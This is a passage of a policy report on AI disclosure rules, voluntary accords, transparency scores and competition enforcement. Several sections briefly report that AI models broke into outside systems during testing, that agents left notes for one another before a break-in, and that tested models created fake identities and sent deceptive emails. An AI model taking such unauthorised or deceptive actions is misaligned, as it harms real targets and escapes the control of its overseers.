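The public and its representatives learn about frontier AI from companies' legally required reports, their voluntary disclosures, leaks by insiders and tests by independent researchers. Some of this information reaches a regulator but not the public. The table lists the formal channels.

| Channel | What companies tell | Who learns it | What becomes public | When |
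|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | which models pass a compute threshold, and how the company manages their risks | European Commission | a list of the models, minus trade secrets | within two weeks of passing the threshold or expecting to |
| US order of 2023 | large training runs and large chip clusters | Commerce Department | nothing | revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | safety policies, serious incidents, risks of internal use | the public and a state office | policies and release reports | at release; incidents within 15 days |
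| New York's RAISE Act | safety policies, serious incidents | the public and a state office | policies | incidents within 72 hours, starting in 2027 |
| White House framework | models that a company chooses to submit | federal officials | nothing | up to 30 days before release |
| September accord | results of audits | the company's own board | no reported duty to publish | no reported deadline |
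| Stock market filings | finances, large contracts, risks | investors | almost everything | at listing, then every quarter |

Only the revoked American order would have required companies to report how many chips they had in one place.

### Europe's threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to society, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

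The threshold is low for a frontier lab. Suppose an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, about 40% of its peak speed at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 100,000 would reach the threshold in:

10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds

That is about three days. Labs plan large runs well in advance, so the Commission should often learn of a model before training begins and long before customers do.

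Some strong models, such as DeepSeek's V3, fall below the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and under its guidance, autonomy and tool use can be decisive. A developer can argue that its model is an exception despite being above the threshold, but the Commission may reject the argument.

The public learns much less. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets, and developers must publish a summary of their training data. Developers must give the Commission's AI Office documentation on how much compute a model took if the office requests it, but these rules don't require them to disclose who owned the chips.

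The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Before then, it relied on what its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still prefers to start with them. It can now also demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

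The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has also opened a whistleblower channel. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

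Those investigations would test the law's exemption for research. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts doubt that the law covers such incidents. If the experts are right, the Commission could know that a powerful model exists but have little authority over how the lab uses it before release.

Staffing is another limit. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Those 72 people supervise every large developer that sells in the EU. Anthropic alone had at least 1,334 employees in August, the number who answered its survey on AI's future.

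The Commission has asked for 38 more staff from the 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined those two teams, the total would be 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, suggests that the office focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible while frontier development is so concentrated.

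### American reporting rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to an official count of compute. It required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department, along with safety test results and who held the weights. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so reaching that threshold would take about 50,000 H100s in one data centre.

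The reports were confidential, and an owner could have stayed below the cluster threshold by spreading its chips over many smaller sites. Even so, the government would have directly received much of the information that Epoch AI has to infer from sales figures and power capacity. The department proposed quarterly reports in 2024 but never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

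States have partly filled the gap. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

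SB 53 also covers models that a lab has not released. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models has no such requirement. California doesn't publish these summaries, and the law doesn't require labs to report how much compute they use.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws are open to challenge because President Trump in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

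The penalties are also small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, but it works only for violations that outsiders can see.

### The framework the public could not read

On 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies went to Washington to review the draft framework for testing new models that the June order called for. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Some smaller companies also attended, but a source told Nolan (2026), for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed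 the framework itself.

Outsiders know about the framework's text only from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but Nolan's source said it defines neither term clearly. Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a version as close to final as possible, and officials from several agencies then review it. The list of trusted partners who get early access is also secret.

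During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment and the developer's employees would have limited access to it, which could restrict internal use. However, the developer may have already used the model for months by the time it is almost ready for launch, and a company that objects can decline to submit its model.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and people who work with them disagree about whether that helps or harms the models. Their developers would avoid the delay and could catch up with the leaders. But customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, which would strengthen the largest labs.

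There is little sign of that harm so far. Open-weight models' share of use among Databricks' customers roughly quadrupled in the months around the August meeting. But this figure covers only one company's customers, and a government contractor or bank may care more about official approval than most buyers do.

The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. If a problem appears after release, a lab can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards, but nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release is more useful for open models. Still, a voluntary American review would have limited reach, because Chinese companies develop most of the leading open-weight models.

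The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, who had already criticised the selection of users, sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian-led federal body in charge. All three complain that without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike.

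### The September accord

After a summer of security incidents, the White House turned to self-regulation. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

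Trump published this one-page document. He called it "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

An outside auditor could learn a great deal, including about models that customers have never seen. But under the reported terms, the auditor gives its findings to the company's own board, and no one has to publish them or give them to a regulator. A listed company's financial auditor, by contrast, has to publish an opinion on the accounts. Financial auditors also follow detailed common standards, whereas each AI company could agree on different tests with its auditor.

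The reported signatories don't include Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, which together owned about 35% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The next day the FTC announced an inquiry into possible harm to consumers from AI companies. *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the inquiry as the first major US regulatory action since the incidents.

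### The Transparency Index

Companies can choose to publish more than the law requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. It used 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use and effects.

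Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into taking part.

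The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Four companies were scored for the first time in 2025, at 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for about half the fall. The questions were also harder. The researchers wrote 55 new ones, kept nine unchanged and adapted the rest.

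Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. This drop is better evidence of growing secrecy than the average score because it does not depend on how the questions were worded, although the researchers contacted a somewhat different group of companies.

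Compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Nine questions cover it, including the operations in the final training run, the compute used for experiments, the hardware, the energy and the company that supplied the machines. The average score was 26%. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero, Google and xAI answered one question each, and Meta answered two. Together, these five companies, whose labs used about 38% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, answered four of 45 questions.

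A company can score zero even when some of the relevant information is public. Anthropic had publicly named Amazon and Google as suppliers but got no credit, probably because the index scores disclosures about a particular model.

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, answered all nine. Wan and colleagues take the wide range of scores as evidence that secrecy is mainly a choice. That is persuasive for basic facts such as a model's supplier, but less so for compute, because IBM and Writer were not competing at the frontier and a competitor would learn much more from OpenAI's figures than from IBM's. IBM put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, about 2% of the estimated training cost of GPT-4.5.

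IBM spent $4 million on data and $2 million each on searching for good settings, the final pre-training run and later training. The final pre-training run was only a fifth of the total, which supports Korinek and Vipra's warning that estimates based on that run alone are too low.

### Filings and leaks

Stock market filings in 2026 disclosed information that regulators and researchers had not obtained. Anthropic's S-1 revealed how much it must pay its main cloud suppliers, which contracts it can leave, and how little voting power Google's and Amazon's newest shares in the company carry. SpaceX's filing gave the price of Anthropic's lease. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such a document, so these disclosures are more reliable than claims made in an interview or in a memo about a competitor.

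Filings report dollar amounts, however, and converting them into compute requires a price per unit. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. At the $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, that would buy about 0.9 million H100e. At the $1.95 that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was paying at the end of 2024, it would buy about 2.2 million. The 0.9 million estimate is more plausible for a contract signed during a shortage, but the filing's dollar amount alone can't confirm it.

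Large technology companies have published accounts for years without showing how much compute their labs use, so Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share of Google's chips. Basu reported in September that OpenAI would delay its own share offering, so OpenAI, which probably uses the most compute of any lab, has not had to publish a comparable document.

Filings are also biased, because companies list possible dangers partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

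Other information arrives late or through leaks. At a conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents struggling with test tasks began leaving notes for one another. The public learned of the break-in about two months after these first signs. In September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the incidents. Leaks can expose what a company would not disclose, but outsiders cannot rely on them or judge how much remains hidden.

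### Testing and reproducing results

Independent testers can check some of what companies say if they have access, skill and compute. The UK's AI Security Institute has all three to some degree. In July it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

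An ordinary customer could not have run this test, because the companies do not sell the models without those safeguards. The institute also published the result, although it embarrassed the developers and the institute, whose tests had affected real targets. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the count is a poor basis for comparing the two models' safety.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025, more than the EU's AI Office has in its safety team. Unlike the AI Office, the institute has no legal right to demand access to a model, so it depends on the labs' cooperation. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models under voluntary agreements.

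Universities have neither legal powers nor comparable compute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to "reproduce, scrutinise, or challenge" claims about frontier systems. The paper is a review with no new measurements, but simple arithmetic supports the claim. At the training speed assumed earlier, a university with 1,000 H100s would need almost ten months for a run of 10^25 operations and about eight years for one of 10^26.

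Free cloud credits can help researchers, but as Marciniak points out, they can also make them dependent on the companies they are supposed to scrutinise. Five of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed that they give outside researchers credits for their models.

Checking a claim often takes far less compute than training a model. To repeat a published test, a researcher needs access to the model and the original code and prompts. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released enough material for others to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, which could inflate a score because the model would have already seen some of the questions. More compute for universities would not solve either problem, but labs could publish their code and prompts at little expense.

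### Secrecy and confidential reporting

Companies and governments have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Publishing a test for dangerous cyber skills could show attackers what to look for, or let a developer train its model to pass. Details of data-centre security could help thieves steal a model's weights. Competitors could use information about a company's training methods and compute budgets to avoid expensive mistakes.

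These reasons apply to some facts much more than others. The White House could keep its test questions classified and still publish the definition of a covered model, the deadlines and a way to appeal. In the Transparency Index, eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think this level of detail does little or no harm to security. They also suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, a reason unrelated to safety.

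Confidential reporting is a compromise between public disclosure and secrecy. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain the removal and keep the full version for five years. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but from 2027 the state must publish an anonymized annual summary of those reports.

A regulator could treat compute in the same way, by collecting each lab's figure in confidence and publishing only the total. If the total for the five largest labs were 6.13 million H100e and OpenAI knew that it had 1.74 million, it could calculate only that the other four had 4.39 million between them. The regulator could also publish the HHI without revealing any competitor's exact figure. With only three labs, however, each could use the total and the HHI to work out the other two figures, so this method protects confidential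 figures less well as the industry becomes more concentrated.

If companies report in confidence, the public would also have to trust the regulator to notice a false or missing figure, and the AI Office has 34 people for regulation and compliance. Outside checks would make its oversight easier to trust. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a modest example from 16 November, when the AI Office briefed an advisory forum with business and civil-society members on its enforcement work, recent incidents and the automation of AI research.

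## What competition authorities have examined and done

Competition authorities in Britain, the United States and the European Union have been examining frontier AI since 2023, but they have produced many more studies than orders. Growing large by building data centres or winning customers does not break competition law, so an authority that wants to intervene has to show how a particular deal or practice would weaken competition.

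### How a powerful company could shut out competitors

Lawyers and economists call such an explanation a theory of harm. Five are common in AI:

| Theory of harm | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Denying rivals an input | A cloud company refuses chips to a lab that competes with its own |
| Bundling | A software company adds its own AI assistant to a package customers already buy |
| Favouring one's own products | A cloud company gives its own models better prices or easier set-up on its platform |
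| A partnership that works like a merger | A cloud company gains influence over a lab through investment and exclusive contracts |
| Buying a distribution channel | A chipmaker buys the website where developers find models |

The company needs a motive as well as the ability. Refusing to supply a competitor means losing a customer, so it pays only if:

share of the competitor's sales captured × competitor's sales × profit margin > profit lost on the refused supply

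Suppose a cloud company earns $3 billion a year in profit from renting chips to a lab with sales of $20 billion. Without the chips, the lab would close, and a quarter of its sales would move to the cloud company's own model, which has a 50% margin. The cloud company would gain $2.5 billion and lose $3 billion, so refusing to rent to the lab would leave it $500 million worse off. In a shortage, however, it could immediately rent the chips to someone else and lose almost none of the rental profit.

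The 2026 shortage therefore makes this theory more plausible, but the largest compute owners have not behaved that way towards Anthropic. Google, Amazon and SpaceX all rent large amounts of compute to it, although they develop competing models. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to keep it supplied.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) argues in *AI Foundation Models* (2024) that AI threatens established products such as search engines and office software, which may give their owners a further motive to control how AI develops. It cites Copilot, which Microsoft built into Office, Windows and Bing, as an example. The CMA says this kind of integration can help customers but could also make it harder for them to choose another assistant.

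Labs could use similar tactics against companies that build applications on their models. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that control of the infrastructure will determine whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs shape future applications. The labs' growing share of the coding-tool market fits this concern, but they may simply have made better tools.

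### Higher prices and lower wages

Market power in AI could also hurt workers. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. Firms in one sector adopt AI and stop employing unskilled workers, who all move to another sector, such as care. As workers crowd into that sector, each additional one produces less, so their wages fall.

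In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms either adopt AI completely or not at all, so a small rise in its price does not bring back the jobs it displaced. The displaced workers still have lower wages and also pay more for whatever firms produce with AI, a combination Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". In a standard trade model, a higher price for AI would help these workers, because firms would replace some of the AI with labour.

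The supplier charges each firm a usage fee for every unit of AI and a fixed access fee. The usage fee raises running costs. The access fee reduces the number of firms that can cover their fixed costs, which leaves customers with less variety. The model expresses the effect on national welfare as three ratios multiplied together:

welfare with AI ÷ welfare without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (new income ÷ old income)

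Here α is the share of household spending that goes to the sector using AI, φ is the access fee, *F* is a firm's other fixed cost, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products.

Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 3 and AI cuts unit costs by 20%, including the usage fee. The first ratio is then 1.25^0.5, or 1.118, a gain of about 12%. But the supplier can raise the access fee until firms would do just as well without AI. If wages stayed the same, the fee would reach that point at about 56% of *F*, and the second ratio would be 0.64^0.25, or 0.894. Multiplying 1.118 by 0.894 gives 1, so the loss of variety cancels the gain from lower costs. The fees also go abroad, which reduces the country's income.

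A regulator that capped only one fee would achieve little, because the supplier could raise the other. If it capped the price per token, for example, a lab might demand larger minimum payments.

Athey and Scott Morton assume a single supplier, which is far from the market of 2026, where three large labs compete and open-weight models are much cheaper. They acknowledge that open models can limit market power. They also assume that AI is imported, which fits most countries better than the United States, although they think this can approximate a country whose AI profits do not spread widely.

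The wage result depends heavily on the assumption that firms adopt AI fully or not at all. If firms could automate slightly less when AI became more expensive, a price rise might help displaced workers. The model is not estimated from real data, so it is better evidence of how the harm could arise than of how large it would be.

### What the British and American studies found

The CMA began its first review of AI foundation models on 4 May 2023, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Initial Report on AI Foundation Models* (2023). It consulted more than 70 companies, academics and other groups, and reported that September. The CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* sets out seven principles that companies had no legal duty to follow, including open access to inputs, freedom to switch between models and no anti-competitive bundling.

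By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. It had found over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said "we have real concerns" (CMA press release). The number of partnerships is weak evidence of harm, because a routine distribution agreement counts as much as a multibillion-dollar investment. The CMA accepted that independent developers may need partnerships to succeed, and noted that developers had released more than 120 models since its first report.

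A separate CMA investigation into cloud services ended in July 2025. Its panel recommended that the CMA consider special obligations for Amazon and Microsoft, but imposed no remedy itself.

In January 2024, the US FTC used its legal power to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about three partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic, and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

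FTC staff found that the labs had to spend a large part of this money on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies also received shares and some rights to revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in the labs' decisions.

The staff identified three dangers. A cloud company might limit other labs' access to compute, and contracts or technical barriers might make it hard for its partner to leave. The cloud company could also learn about its partner's models, finances and customers, and use that knowledge to develop competing products. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said the report showed how such partnerships can lock in start-ups and deprive them of important inputs.

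The staff were more cautious in their own conclusions, and did not define a market or assess whether anyone had broken the law. Anthropic's later contracts support the concern about switching, because they let it leave Google and Amazon early only after a serious breach. But Anthropic also rents from Microsoft and SpaceX, so its first two partners have not locked it into using only their services.

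The FTC published the report on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) described statements from the commission's incoming majority as clues to future policy. Seven months later, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance as uncertain.

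### Partnerships that merger law did not reach

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block a deal only if it meets the legal test for a merger. One company must gain at least "material influence" over another, and the companies must have large enough sales or market shares in Britain. The CMA examined five AI deals under these rules and stopped none.

| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
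|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | no jurisdiction, May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | cleared, September 2024 | a merger, but little threat to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | no jurisdiction, September 2024 | British sales and market shares were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | no jurisdiction, November 2024 | Alphabet had not gained material influence |
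| Microsoft and OpenAI | no jurisdiction, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |

Only the Inflection decision assessed the effect on competition. It also set a useful precedent, because the CMA treated hiring most of a company's staff and licensing its technology as a merger.

The OpenAI case shows how a gradual partnership can escape review. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, when OpenAI was a small research company. British law normally gives the authority only four months to act after such a step becomes public. Microsoft later invested billions more, but the CMA judged that it never moved from influence to control, so there was no new merger to review.

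In 2024, the CMA suspected that some AI developers and their investors had structured partnerships to avoid merger rules, though it named no examples.

### Small sales and a $13 billion price

Bologa (2026) explains in *AI Antitrust* that the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales above €250 million. Nvidia's planned purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face would not meet this threshold, because Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about $150 million a year.

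Turnover is a poor measure of Hugging Face's importance because the company lets people download models for free. Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue. Nvidia may be paying for expected growth or for influence over which chips developers use, but a turnover test measures neither. The United States uses mainly the value of a deal to decide which mergers companies must report, so its rules cover a purchase of this size.

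The US Department of Justice is reportedly asking whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to tie developers to its chips and proprietary CUDA software. European officials are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open to other companies' hardware. Ten civil society organisations have urged European authorities to investigate, warning that Europe could become less dependent on foreign models but more dependent on Nvidia's chips.

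Nvidia could not easily withhold open models altogether, because developers could publish weights on another website. A subtler danger is that Hugging Face's tools might gradually work better on Nvidia's chips than on others. Nvidia already supplies about two-thirds of AI computing power, so even a modest advantage could affect many buyers.

An EU court case could affect how Europe handles such deals. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers divide AI chips among tasks. Run:ai's sales were also below the EU threshold, but Italy asked the European Commission to review the deal under a rule that lets national authorities refer cases. The Commission approved it without conditions that December.

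Nvidia nevertheless challenged the Commission's right to review it, and Bologa reports that the court is due to rule this month. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will probably find it harder to review purchases of small companies. If it loses, a national authority with suitable powers could still refer a case such as the Hugging Face deal to the Commission.

In a case about conduct rather than a merger, the FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other chipmakers and also competes in data-centre chips. The concern is that Arm could gain an advantage over its competitors by using its control of designs they need.

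The FTC's separate inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic became public in September 2026. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a review of unfair or deceptive practices and of possible harm to consumers from AI agents, and reports that the agency was preparing formal demands for information. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency launched the investigation earlier in the year and is also examining METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The inquiry could strengthen consumer protection without changing who controls compute or models.

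### How long the authorities took

The table measures both delays from the event in the first column.

| Event | First study or review | Delay | Result | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | CMA review, 4 May 2023 | 5 months | voluntary principles, 18 September 2023 | 10 months |
| Microsoft's larger investment in OpenAI, 23 January 2023 | CMA request for comments, 8 December 2023 | 10 months | no jurisdiction, 5 March 2025 | 25 months |
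| The same investment | FTC orders for information, 25 January 2024 | 12 months | staff report, 17 January 2025 | 24 months |
| Google's $2 billion commitment to Anthropic, 27 October 2023 | FTC orders for information, 25 January 2024 | 3 months | CMA finds no jurisdiction, 19 November 2024 | 13 months |
| Nvidia's deal for Run:ai, 24 April 2024 | European Commission accepts the case, 31 October 2024 | 6 months | approval, 20 December 2024 | 8 months |
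| Meta's ban on competing chatbots in WhatsApp, October 2025 | Italian proceedings, November 2025 | 1 month | order to suspend the ban, December 2025 | 2 months |
| Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face, 3 September 2026 | reported US inquiry, 28 October 2026 | 2 months | none by 5 December | 3 months so far |

Only the Italian case led to an order restricting a company. Meta had changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, while Meta's own assistant remained available. Italy's competition authority used interim measures, which let it act before completing its investigation if waiting could cause serious harm. An authority can probably move this quickly only when a practice is easy to identify and reverse.

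The length of these delays also depends on the dates chosen. The CMA's delay in starting its review of the OpenAI partnership was more than four years, rather than ten months, if measured from Microsoft's first investment in 2019. The Run:ai decision took eight months, but the court's ruling on whether the Commission could make that decision will come about 32 months after the deal.

### Active competition and the risk of a bust

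Some critics think intervention could do more harm than good. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2024) supports enforcement in AI but warns against hasty reactions. AEI's *In AI Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* contends that judging competition by the number of firms reverses cause and effect, because companies innovate to change the market. On this view, a concentrated market may be the temporary result of a successful product, whose profits encourage others to compete.

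Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business spending on model access by 2025, which lends some support to the case against early intervention. Rules designed to restrain the leader in 2023 would have targeted a company that soon lost its lead. Athey and Scott Morton, who favour stronger competition, also recognise that limiting profits too severely could discourage investment in frontier models.

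This argument is less persuasive for acquisitions. For instance, requiring Hugging Face to treat all chips equally would not stop Nvidia from designing a better chip. Competition among labs also does little to weaken a supplier they all depend on.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* gives one reason to expect this: the largest technology companies can survive losses that would ruin smaller ones.

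In a severe bust, the richest companies could buy assets cheaply and have a better legal argument for doing so, because US merger law makes an exception for a failing company when no other buyer would do less harm to competition. Existing contracts make this scenario plausible, since a default could give Google the lease on a data centre meant for Anthropic.

A bust could also help newcomers by lowering the price of chips and data-centre space. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could support later innovation, as abandoned infrastructure did after earlier booms. But the post says the benefits would probably not spread as widely this time, because the conditions that helped in the past are missing. Published weights would remain available if their developer went bankrupt, but anyone running a large model would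 still need compute, and the hyperscalers own most of it.

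## Comparing the pace of concentration and understanding

Lawyers call the tendency of law to lag behind technology the pacing problem. Larry Downes described it in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected essays on the problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In his own essay, Marchant blames the gap on laws that assume a technology will stay the same, and on legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower. In 1990, for example, the US Congress tied requirements for reducing smog to one ozone standard, although the Environmental Protection Agency had to review that standard regularly under the same law. The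 agency changed the standard in 1997, and the requirements no longer made sense. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations could become outdated in the same way if the European Commission does not update it.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in 1980. People can easily change a new technology, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could predict the air pollution it would cause.

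*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to control because interest groups form around it and resist change. Frontier AI already has such groups. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion, for instance, give its suppliers and their lenders a strong interest in the company's growth.

The events of 2026 fit Collingridge's dilemma only partly. A single government directive took Fable 5 offline, so a closed model held by one company is still easy to stop. Published weights, finished data centres and contracts that run into the 2030s are much harder to undo. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also recommended keeping several options open, because many small units leave more room to change course than a few large ones. Concentration therefore makes a model easier to switch off but also increases dependence on the company that supplies it.

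### Putting two percentages on one scale

Neither idea includes a rate of change. To test whether control of AI is concentrating faster than public understanding is growing, one must measure both in the same unit over the same period.

The amount of compute is the wrong measure of concentration to compare with public awareness, because compute can triple year after year but awareness cannot exceed 100%. If 26% of people know something, that share can triple only once. Awareness would therefore fall behind compute even if everyone became well informed.

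A fairer test compares the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute with the share of US adults who have heard a lot about AI. Percentages near 0 or 100 tend to move slowly, so statisticians often convert them to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The result is zero at 50% and rises without limit as *p* approaches 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.50.

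For ownership, the fraction inside the brackets is the hyperscalers' compute divided by everyone else's. If both groups triple their holdings, the log-odds do not change, so growth in the total does not affect the comparison.

Neither Epoch AI nor Pew makes this comparison, but their published figures are enough for it. Epoch AI puts the hyperscalers' share at 63% in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% seven quarters later:

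(0.895 − 0.532) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 0.21 a year

In surveys by Pew Research Center, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. Over four years, that is:

(−0.080 + 1.046) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.24 a year

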